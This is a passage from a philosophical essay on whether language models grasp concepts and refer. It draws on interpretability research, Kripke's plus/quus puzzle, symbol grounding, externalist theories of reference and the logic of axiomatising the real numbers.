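Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a model might likewise recover some relations between concepts from what people wrote. As evidence, Piantadosi and Hill cite findings that the activations of text-trained models reflect human judgments of similarity, and even much of the structure of colour space. But similarity is a weak relation. The numbers 7 and 8, for example, are similar in many ways, but only 7 is prime. As *A Philosophical Introduction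 to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual role theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them.

Another of their examples shows that inner relations can leave a symbol's meaning open. They say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose a system has an operation ∗ and two values, a and b, such that a ∗ a = a and every other combination gives b. The same table makes ∗ mean "and" if a is true and b is false, but "or" if a is false and b is true. To choose between these readings, we have to look outside the table, for example at which value leads the system to assert a sentence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even a theory based on inference has to tie meanings to some interaction with the world, as when someone sees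 a cat and says "this is a cat".

### Three kinds of understanding

Piantadosi and Hill held that one can tell what a model means only by looking at how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or its training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these states by trying to work out which computations a trained network performs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use results from this field to distinguish three kinds of understanding. They assume that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they look for an internal mechanism that could supply each kind.

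Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. It does this through features, which are usually directions in the space of a model's activations. The further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly that feature is active. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for mentions of it in many languages, and that reached its highest values only for that bridge. To test whether the model used this feature or merely produced it as a by-product, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed that the feature played a causal role in its output.

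Understanding the state of the world adds facts that could have been otherwise. Some of these are fixed in training, for instance when a network's weights (the settings that training adjusts) make the bridge feature activate a feature for San Francisco. The network has to keep others up to date. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A single move in Othello can turn over many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still gave legal moves after openings the researchers had kept out of its training. They could read from its activations whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model chose moves that were legal on that board but not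 on the real one.

Principled understanding unifies many facts under one rule. It relies on a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a reusable procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on only some of them. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had added a penalty for large weights, which favours compact methods over memorised answers. They disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that a general method had formed before the accuracy jumped. The jump came as the penalty removed the memorised answers.

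None of these mechanisms is a stored definition. Nobody gave the network a definition of addition modulo 113, and it had no means of stating one. Conversely, a model could memorise the sentence "a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself" and reproduce it on request without any mechanism that distinguishes primes from other numbers. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, researchers can test the suspicion that a machine has "only a definition" by checking whether any mechanism in it does what the definition describes.

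One reason for caution about these results is that Othello and modular addition are small, closed worlds, and the networks trained on them are far simpler than a commercial language model. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a large model is a "motley mix" of sound procedures, memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts, all working in parallel. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to the content could overwhelm it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument when the premises were absurd. People tend to make the same mistake, though Beckmann and Queloz think they are better at overriding their shortcuts. A model may therefore contain a mechanism for understanding and still not use it in a given answer.

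### Why competence is not enough

Philosophers disagree about whether correct use is enough for understanding or whether inner structure matters too. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery, so a mathematics student shouldn't wait for an "inner light" to go on but should practise the moves until she can make them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) disagree in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They think people use the concept of understanding to keep track of robust competence, which is ability that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. We want to know which doctor to trust and which teacher to learn from, usually before we have seen much of their work. Past performance is a poor guide, since two students can get the same perfect mark when one has memorised the answers and the other could solve new problems. We therefore ask them to explain a principle or say what would happen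 if things were different. Their answers are evidence of how their minds are organised, and that organisation explains why only one student's competence will hold up on new problems.

Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves enough of the domain's structure to help predict and compress the data. Signs of understanding include explaining principles, predicting new cases, handling hard or hypothetical ones, and making systematic errors. Robust competence can also have other sources, as with Achilles, who wins battles mostly through strength and reflexes. Kepler, by contrast, predicted the planets' motions because he had grasped the shape of their orbits.

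This is a good reason not to equate understanding with a record of correct answers. But the signs we usually rely on to recognize understanding in people may not work for machines. A person who can explain the principle behind a calculation can usually apply it, because people rarely acquire one ability without the other. A language model is trained on a great many explanations and might learn to produce them without being able to apply the principles they describe. It might also understand something without being able to explain it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding takes the form of a few simple principles partly because people have to show it to others and teach it. A system trained only to predict is under no such pressure, and could end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow.

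### Tacit knowledge

English speakers say "the dogs bark" and "the dog barks", but most couldn't state the agreement rule they are following. They don't consult a description of the rule, but it isn't a coincidence that they conform to it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge to argue that language models can have it too.

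Davies's account places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional program has explicit knowledge if it stores the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up when someone asks. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit the rule. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its answers so far might not show which rule, if either, describes how it works. Tacit knowledge requires that when many inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single mechanism causally explains all of them. A network that had memorised each answer separately would fail this condition even if every answer were correct.

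Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge, because he required inputs with the same meaning to share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a network can process such representations alike as long as they are close together, as they are in modern language models. One can test for a common mechanism by changing it and seeing what else changes. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single mechanism were responsible. But other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't show where the mechanism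 is. Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary.

Tacit knowledge differs from both description and acquaintance. Holding a description requires having the concepts that make it up, but an English speaker can follow the rule of subject-verb agreement without having the concept of a grammatical subject. Acquaintance requires awareness, and people are usually unaware of what they know tacitly. If tacit knowledge of how to use a concept is enough for having it, then direct grasp exists and requires neither consciousness nor special contact with the numbers themselves. A person or a machine might know in this way that 2 comes before 3.

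Philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge is enough for grasping a concept. Some deny that it is knowledge at all, partly because it tends to work for only one purpose. A speaker uses her tacit grammar to form and understand sentences, but can't use it to win an argument about grammar. But the concept of a prime number has to work in proofs, calculations and puzzles about pebbles. A mechanism that worked in only one of these would be too narrow to count as the concept, so a defender of the view has to require that the rest of the system can use the mechanism's results.

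### Plus and quus

The hardest problem for the view comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke chose a low one for convenience.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this is what she meant by "+" all along. Perhaps she meant *quus*, which Kripke defines as follows:

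x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5. The sceptic accepts her arithmetic but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

Nanda's network computes addition modulo 113, a natural rule that behaves much like this seemingly contrived example. The rule agrees with ordinary addition for every pair of whole numbers below 57, because the largest such sum is 56 + 56 = 112. For 68 + 57, it gives 12 instead of 125.

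She can't answer the sceptic by saying that she was following a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps, put them together and count the result. She has also applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can give the word a deviant meaning that fits all of them. Appealing to experience doesn't help either. Kripke points out that even if she had a special headache whenever she thought of plus, she couldn't work out from the headache that she should answer 125. This is also a problem for the view that grasp requires conscious acquaintance, since its defenders would have to explain how an experience could settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

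The most natural reply appeals to dispositions. Even before she did the sum, she was disposed to answer 125 if anyone asked, and someone who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. Kripke has several objections. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, we want to say that she means plus and adds badly, but a simple dispositional theory implies that she means some other function and computes it perfectly. The theory could count only what she would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and no errors. But we can't say what counts as an error unless we already know which function she means. Finally, meaning plus is supposed to determine what she *should* answer, which a disposition to give an answer does not do.

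Kripke applies the same reasoning to machines. A calculator has finitely many parts and can break. Whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what its designer intended it to compute, not on its physical structure alone. With a trained network, even the intended computation is unclear, because its developers didn't write the procedure it uses. Beckmann and Queloz mention a proposal that training gives a network's internal states a function by selecting them for their effects. On this proposal, a state can be active when it shouldn't be. This is a promising way to make sense of error, but the training examples are finite, and if all of them fit both plus and quus, it isn't obvious why the function should be to compute plus.

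Including inner structure in the account of grasp seems to rule out quus as Kripke defined it, which is an advantage over relying on past answers. If a person or machine adds digit by digit and carries, and nothing in the process depends on whether a number has reached 57, then we can tell in advance that the answer to 68 + 57 will be 125. But the difficulty returns with numbers too large for the mechanism. Its wiring is the same whether we say that it computes plus and fails on those numbers or that it perfectly computes another function that matches plus up to that point.

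Plus is also a simpler rule than quus in our usual notation, which may explain why people and networks tend to learn it. Queloz and Beckmann give a way to make this comparison precise. Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to state a rule M, and L(D | M) the number needed to state the data D, given the rule. The best rule minimises L(M) + L(D | M). Plus and quus fit the past sums equally well, so L(D | M) is the same for both, and the better rule is the one that takes fewer bits to state. In our usual notation that is plus, because the definition of quus contains the definition of plus and adds to it. But the sceptic would reply that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and he is asking whether there is such a fact.

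One could insist that meaning plus is a basic state of mind that doesn't consist in anything else, which would be a strong form of direct grasp. Kripke thought this left it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many sums. He concluded that nothing about a person considered on her own makes it true that she meant plus. In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, other speakers may say that she means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so if she begins to give answers like 5. The sceptic can ask the same question about the whole community, which has also done only finitely many sums. Kripke's solution describes when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. A community could in principle apply the same test to a machine.

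Many philosophers reject Kripke's conclusion, but his problem applies to people as well as machines. Both have answered only finitely many addition problems, and both work by finite mechanisms that sometimes go wrong. If these facts are not enough to give a network the concept of addition, then people also need something more, and anyone who thinks people have it needs to say what it is.

### What the view predicts

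Researchers can check some consequences of this view. If a system grasps the concept of a prime number, it should say that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, and it should classify 91 as not prime when given the factors 7 and 13. The same mechanism should contribute to both, so a suitable change to it would alter how the system sorts numbers as well as what it says about primes. Agreement between definition and use alone would be weaker evidence, because a system could have memorised the definition and the usual examples separately.

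The agreement needn't be perfect. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck once gave 57 as an example of a prime, although it is 3 × 19. Nobody concludes that he lacked the concept, since he could have found the mistake with a moment's calculation and would have corrected it. On this view, a system would lack the concept if it regularly defined primes correctly but still called 57 prime after working out its factors.

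## The view that reference is borrowed from a community of speakers

Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition she looks up leads only to more characters. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to ask how symbols in a computer could come to have meaning. Grounding is what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, and Harnad thought it had to start with the senses. A system that could recognize horses and stripes by sight could attach symbols to those abilities, then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Russell also thought that chains of definitions must end outside language, but he required awareness, whereas Harnad required a working connection to the senses. *Language writ large*, a later dialogue with ChatGPT, argues that language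 models lack this connection completely.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict the second islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies in his place. It manages small talk, and when the first islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it sends back praise like her friend's. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

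Bender and Koller concluded that a system with access only to the form of language can't learn meaning, and that a sensitive enough test would reveal this. The prediction about tests has not held up well. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting people's messages can't help someone fend off a bear. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, because people have written a great deal about them. But one can accept this and still think that an octopus that had read as much wouldn't know what its words stood for.

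### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to show that no amount of text would let a language model know what words stand for. In his simplified picture, a speaker has a set of concepts K, an equally large set of words W, a map L that pairs each concept with a word, and a table P giving the probability of each word in each context. A person learns all four, while a language model starts with W and learns only P. He then imagines a second community in a very different world, whose concepts K′ have nothing in common with K. This community could, however improbably, have equally many concepts, and its words could follow one another with the same probabilities. Because words are arbitrary, both communities could also use the same ones. The model would then learn the same thing from either community, so Nissani concludes that it can't know whether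 a word stands for something in K or something in K′.

A tiny example shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner's whole text consists of three sentences, each repeated equally often:

- Lunch follows breakfast.
- Dinner follows lunch.
- Breakfast follows dinner.

If we replace "breakfast" with "lunch", "lunch" with "dinner" and "dinner" with "breakfast" throughout, each sentence becomes the next and the third becomes the first, so we get the same text back. The learner can't tell which word stands for the morning meal. It can't even tell that the words are about meals, because the same pattern fits the green, yellow and red of a traffic light.

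More text usually breaks such a symmetry. If we add "People eat lunch at noon", the replacement turns it into "People eat dinner at noon", which is not in the text. Nissani doesn't show that any replacement would survive in everything people have written. He relies on the possibility that one would, but remote possibilities raise the same problem for what people mean, as Kripke's quus showed. He also assumes that a language model learns no concepts while learning P, although researchers have found internal features that respond to the same thing under many descriptions. Even if he is right about both, his conclusion follows only if a learner must be able to work out from its own evidence what its words refer to.

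### Gödel and arthritis

Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, that speakers can refer to someone by name without knowing a description that picks him out. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent list of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth about the whole numbers). Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel stole the manuscript. It seems clear that these people would still be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. If "Gödel" were short for "the man who proved incompleteness", they would be talking about Schmidt instead.

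On Kripke's account, somebody first names a thing, others pick up the name from that person, and it passes along a chain of speakers. What the name refers to depends on where the chain began, even if nobody now alive could trace it. This is a form of externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it "with the same reference" as the person she heard it from, a condition that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes. If she hears about Napoleon and decides to call her pet aardvark "Napoleon", her new use of the name does not refer to the emperor.

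Tyler Burge extended the idea from names to concepts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a patient who has arthritis and many true beliefs about it, such as that it is more common in old age. The patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, but gives up this belief when the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have had the concept of arthritis, even though he misunderstood it. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the pain in his thigh. There he would have had a different concept, and what he told the doctor could have been true.

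The student who thought that real numbers were just the solutions of polynomial equations was in a similar position. Her account perfectly fitted the real algebraic numbers, which are the numbers on the line that solve such equations. Yet when the lecturer told her that π was a real number, she concluded that she had been wrong about the real numbers, not right about the real algebraic numbers. She was deferring to him, using the term with the meaning it had for other speakers although she could not define it herself. Deference also explains how a guess about a word's meaning can be wrong. If her guess had determined what she meant by "real number", it would automatically have been correct.

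### Whether language models inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to AI. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants at a picnic might leave it by chance as a trail in the sand, in which case it is about nobody. Or a friend called Luke might text it, having read one short, mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and knowing nothing else about him. The only description Luke has fits Gödel, but his message is still about Peano, and is therefore false. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

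Suppose a language model learns from the sentence that Luke read and produces the same false claim. According to the grounding objection, the model has only forms, and forms don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in its training text have a history of use that connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. The same reply works against Nissani. If two communities happened to produce identical texts, a model trained on either community's texts could refer to that community's things. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, makes this point with Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth, where a different chemical fills the lakes and people call it "water". Two physically identical text-based thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids.

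For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant way. They think that it converses in the ordinary way counts in favour, though they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text to connect him to the world. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most of us would say that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is human, and we readily assume that he wants things and means what he writes. His case shows that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference, but it doesn't settle whether a language model has whatever else reference requires.

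### The intention to defer

The intention in Kripke's condition is the most obvious thing a model might lack. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the view that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. They take more seriously a weaker requirement, that the speaker implicitly intends to use the word as her community does. A small child can have this intention without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a language model can have it, which depends on what intending requires, such as consciousness or goals of its own.

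*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but still presses the objection. It argues that a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature or about how her word came to refer to it, so Luke's ignorance is no evidence that he could refer without that intention. This seems right, since Luke lacks knowledge of Peano but still means to talk about whoever the sentence he read was about.

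Kripke's condition excludes cases like the aardvark, and training partly excludes them in a model, because it penalises the model for departing from the way people use a word. Burge's patient meets a more demanding standard, since he changes his mind because the doctor knows better and presumably wouldn't have done so if a stranger on the bus had contradicted him. A model that gave way to anyone who contradicted it would not be deferring in this sense. If it could distinguish good corrections from bad ones, it would at least behave as if it intended to defer, though philosophers who think that intending requires consciousness would not accept this as enough.

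Perhaps a model's words can refer even if the model refers to nothing. A photocopy of an article about Peano is about Peano, even though the copier intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald as holding that language models don't belong to our speech communities, but that the models' words still refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible. On such a view, a model's sentence about the square root of two could be true of that number even if no one has thought what it says.

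### Referring without understanding

If externalists are right, a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it, so people who ask whether an AI system understands must want to know about more than reference. Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is false. Someone who has heard of the real numbers only once may refer to them while believing that they are all fractions. A language model that borrowed its reference in the same way might have an excellent grasp of the real numbers or almost none.

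Luke can refer to Peano even though his description isn't true of Peano. The popular contrast between people and machines confuses reference with understanding when it assumes that a thinker with only a description can't refer to the thing itself. If a model describes the real numbers poorly, that is a reason to doubt that it understands them, but not yet a reason to think it is talking about something else, or about nothing.

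### What text teaches about the senses

Grounding most plausibly matters for concepts such as red, loud and kick. Chalmers accepts that a thinker without the relevant senses could have these concepts only partially, by deferring to other speakers or by knowing how colours and sounds relate to one another. Mary had this kind of partial concept of red before she left her black-and-white room.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested how much of the structure of colour is present in text. They compared the distances between colour words inside text-trained models with distances in a colour space designed to match human perception, and found that the two arrangements partly agreed. Chalmers cites later work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which text-trained models arranged colours in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images. These results count against the idea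 that a text-trained model knows nothing about colour, but they concern relations between colours. Someone could know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing how any of the three looks.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison. It used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated on eighteen dimensions in two large surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven dimensions were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easily one can picture what it stands for. Six were about particular senses (for instance, how much one experiences a flower by smelling), and five were about movements of parts of the body. The researchers gave four language models essentially the same instructions and ran each model four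 times. They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and the other two models from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation with human ratings on the visual dimension of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean the same ranking of the words. The more closely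 a dimension was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had published little about how the two models differed, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the images. Gemini had also learned from images but matched people on none of the sensory dimensions in the table, which is some reason for caution. All four models are now several generations old.

A newer experiment makes these ratings harder to interpret. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so exposure to images had not been enough to make them match. The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings and tested how similarly it and people arranged English words across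 all the sensory and motor dimensions. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered the senses but not movement, also raised the English correlation, to 0.577. Training on questions and answers helped much less.

This extra training gave the model only numbers that people had written down, and no new senses. A low score on such a test may therefore mean that a model lacks information about human experience, or doesn't use what it has, rather than that it lacks a body. By the same reasoning, a high score doesn't show that the model has what Mary gained when she saw a tomato. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth can respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

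The gap also extends to abstract words. When people freely list properties of abstract concepts, they tend to mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on this task and found a large and consistent gap between their answers and people's. But it also found features related to sensation, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so part of the difference may lie in what the models tend to mention unprompted rather than in what they represent.

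### Whether numbers need grounding

Chalmers argues that a being could think without any senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and can't form mental images. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a being, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference. The theory that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience or imagery might defeat it. He replies that the evidence about people supports this theory for concepts like red but not for mathematical ones, and that even a strong result about people wouldn't settle what other kinds of thinkers need.

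Chalmers calls these arguments far from conclusive, and adds that geometry is a harder case than arithmetic because our idea of space may depend on perception. This matters for the real numbers, which most people first meet as points on a line. He also imagines the pure thinker as conscious, so his case is no evidence that an unconscious system could think about numbers. And anyone who says that the thinker judges that one plus one is two has already assumed that its states are about numbers, which is what Harnad wanted explained. Chalmers would probably appeal to the role those states play in the thinker's reasoning, but that returns us to the view that grasp consists in correct use and inner structure.

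A learner that has only text has more direct access to what number words refer to than to what "bear" refers to. The octopus has received three signals in a row, and one message before another, but it has never encountered a bear. Words can themselves be counted and ordered, so text might ground "three" and "before" directly, without borrowing their reference from the islanders.

This doesn't carry over to all the real numbers, since no text contains infinitely many words. Borrowing doesn't fully solve the problem either. The chain of borrowing for "Peano" ends with Peano, and the one for "elm" ends with trees that somebody could point at. Nobody could have named the square root of two by pointing at it, since even a carefully drawn line is only roughly the right length. Kripke allowed that a name can also begin with a description, as when an astronomer names a planet he has inferred but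 not yet seen. Mathematicians seem to have fixed the reference of "real number" this way, by stating what the numbers must be like. Students and language models can borrow the term, but if the description fits more than one structure, everyone who borrows the term inherits the ambiguity.

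## Whether any description can single out the real numbers

Completeness is the axiom that every non-empty collection of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Whether only one structure fits the description "the complete ordered field" depends on what "every collection" means in this axiom.

In first-order logic, "all" and "some" range only over individual objects, which here are numbers. In second-order logic, they can also range over collections of objects or, almost equivalently, over properties. In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. Axioms are categorical if all their models have the same structure, meaning that one can pair off the members of any two models in a way that preserves sums, products and order.

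### The real numbers and the algebraic numbers

First-order logic can express the axioms for an ordered field, because they mention only individual numbers, but it can't express completeness. The nearest substitute is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula that we can write about addition, multiplication and order. Each axiom states that if the collection of numbers satisfying its formula is non-empty and has an upper bound, it has a least upper bound. This list still excludes the fractions, because those that satisfy "x² < 2" have no least upper bound among the fractions, as the square root of two is not a fraction.

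But the list doesn't exclude the real algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations that the student at the lecture took for all the real numbers. They include the fractions and the square root of two, but not π, as Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882. Adding, multiplying or dividing algebraic numbers gives algebraic numbers, so they form an ordered field. That field is not complete, because the algebraic numbers below π have no least upper bound in it. Any algebraic number u that is an upper bound for them must be greater than π, and any fraction between π and u is a smaller upper bound.

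The first-order axioms are true of the algebraic numbers anyway, because no formula picks out the collection with the gap. This follows from a method that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1948 for removing "all" and "some" from any formula about addition, multiplication and order. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to

b² − 4c ≥ 0

Every formula has an equivalent of this kind, and the same equivalent works for both the real numbers and the algebraic numbers. For a formula with one unknown x, the equivalent only compares polynomials in x with zero. A polynomial can change sign only at its roots, which are algebraic. The formula therefore picks out a finite number of points and intervals with algebraic end points, so no formula can pick out the numbers below π.

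When a formula contains no unknowns, Tarski's method reduces it to a comparison of whole numbers. "Some number has the square 2" is the case in which b = 0 and c = −2, so it becomes 8 ≥ 0, which is true. "Some number has the square −1" becomes −4 ≥ 0, which is false. These comparisons have the same result in the real numbers and the real algebraic numbers, so the two structures satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences about addition, multiplication and order. Tarski's procedure decides all of these sentences, though often very slowly. A machine could use it to answer every such question correctly, but its answers, like a person's, wouldn't show which of the two structures it meant.

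Adding a name for π and axioms about its size rules out the algebraic numbers. But a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem shows that, for any vocabulary we could write down, some other structure still fits the description. To build one, we start with the fractions. Whenever a sentence of the form "there is an x such that …" is true of the real numbers and mentions only numbers already in the collection, we add one such x. We repeat this forever. The resulting collection satisfies the same first-order sentences as the real numbers, but it is countable, meaning we could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on.

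Georg Cantor showed that the real numbers are not countable. Given any numbered list of them, he constructed a new decimal that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it is not on the list. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 in the new decimal avoids numbers with two decimal forms.) The structure that Löwenheim and Skolem's method produces therefore leaves out most of the real numbers, however rich the vocabulary.

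### Infinitesimals and Skolem's paradox

Other unintended models contain too many numbers instead of too few. Suppose we start with all the first-order truths about the real numbers and add a new name c, along with the axioms that c is greater than 0, less than 1, less than 1/2, less than 1/3 and so on. Any finite number of these new axioms is true of the real numbers if c stands for a small enough positive fraction. According to the compactness theorem, if every finite part of a list of first-order axioms has a model, so does the whole list. (If the whole list had no model, it would imply a contradiction, and the proof would use only finitely many of the axioms.) So some structure satisfies every first-order truth about the real numbers and also contains an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every fraction 1/n.

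Completeness fails in this structure too. The infinitesimals have upper bounds, such as 1, but no least upper bound. If a least upper bound u were infinitesimal, 2u would be a larger infinitesimal. If u were not infinitesimal, u/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

The same method gives unintended models of the whole numbers. Hermes and Kirst (2024), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, describe how it works for Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for 0, successor, addition and multiplication. They add a name c and the axioms that c is not 0, not 1, not 2 and so on. In the resulting model, c is larger than every ordinary whole number. The model also contains a number that is the sum of all the numbers up to c, including every ordinary whole number. Reid (2018), in *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem*, shows that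 there are as many countable models of this kind as there are real numbers. Gödel's work implies that some sentence is neither provable nor refutable from the axioms, so we can add either it or its negation. The new axioms leave another sentence open, and every infinite series of such choices leads to a different model.

Mathematicians usually construct the real numbers within set theory, but its standard axioms are also first-order and don't settle which real numbers there are. If the axioms have a model, they have a countable one, as Skolem pointed out in 1922. The axioms also imply that the real numbers are not countable, so this must be true even in a model with only countably many objects. This result, known as Skolem's paradox, is not a contradiction, because "not countable" here means only that the model contains no numbered list of its real numbers. Such a list exists, but it isn't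 one of the sets in the model. Someone could therefore accept all of first-order set theory and repeat Cantor's proof correctly, and everything she said would be true of a structure that leaves out most of the real numbers.

### Second-order axioms

Taken at face value, the second-order axiom of completeness applies to every collection of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. It therefore excludes the algebraic numbers, because those below π have no algebraic least upper bound. It also excludes structures with infinitesimals, because the infinitesimals have no least upper bound either.

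The second-order axioms for a complete ordered field are categorical, which means that all the structures that satisfy them are copies of one another. Suppose that A and B are both complete ordered fields. Both contain 1, 1 + 1 and so on, and therefore copies of all the fractions, which we can pair off. In both fields, the whole numbers have no upper bound. If they had one, they would have a least upper bound u. Since u − 1 would not be an upper bound, some whole number n would be greater than u − 1, but then n + 1 would be greater than u, which is a contradiction. It follows that there are no infinitesimals and that a fraction lies between any two different numbers. Each number x in A is therefore the least upper bound of the fractions below it, and we pair x with the least upper bound of the same fractions in B. This pairs off all the members of the two fields, and one can check that it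 preserves order, sums and products.

This suggests how people might manage to talk about numbers, which cause nothing and which nobody can point to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), an essay by a writer on AI and rationality, imagines a logician who has never heard of whole numbers and tries to work out what someone means by them. He hears that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, and pictures just two numbers, each the successor of the other. His companion rules this out by adding that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. The logician can still picture a second chain beside 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no beginning and no end. To exclude it, they need the second-order axiom of induction, in which S means "the successor of":

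∀P [(P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀n P(n)]

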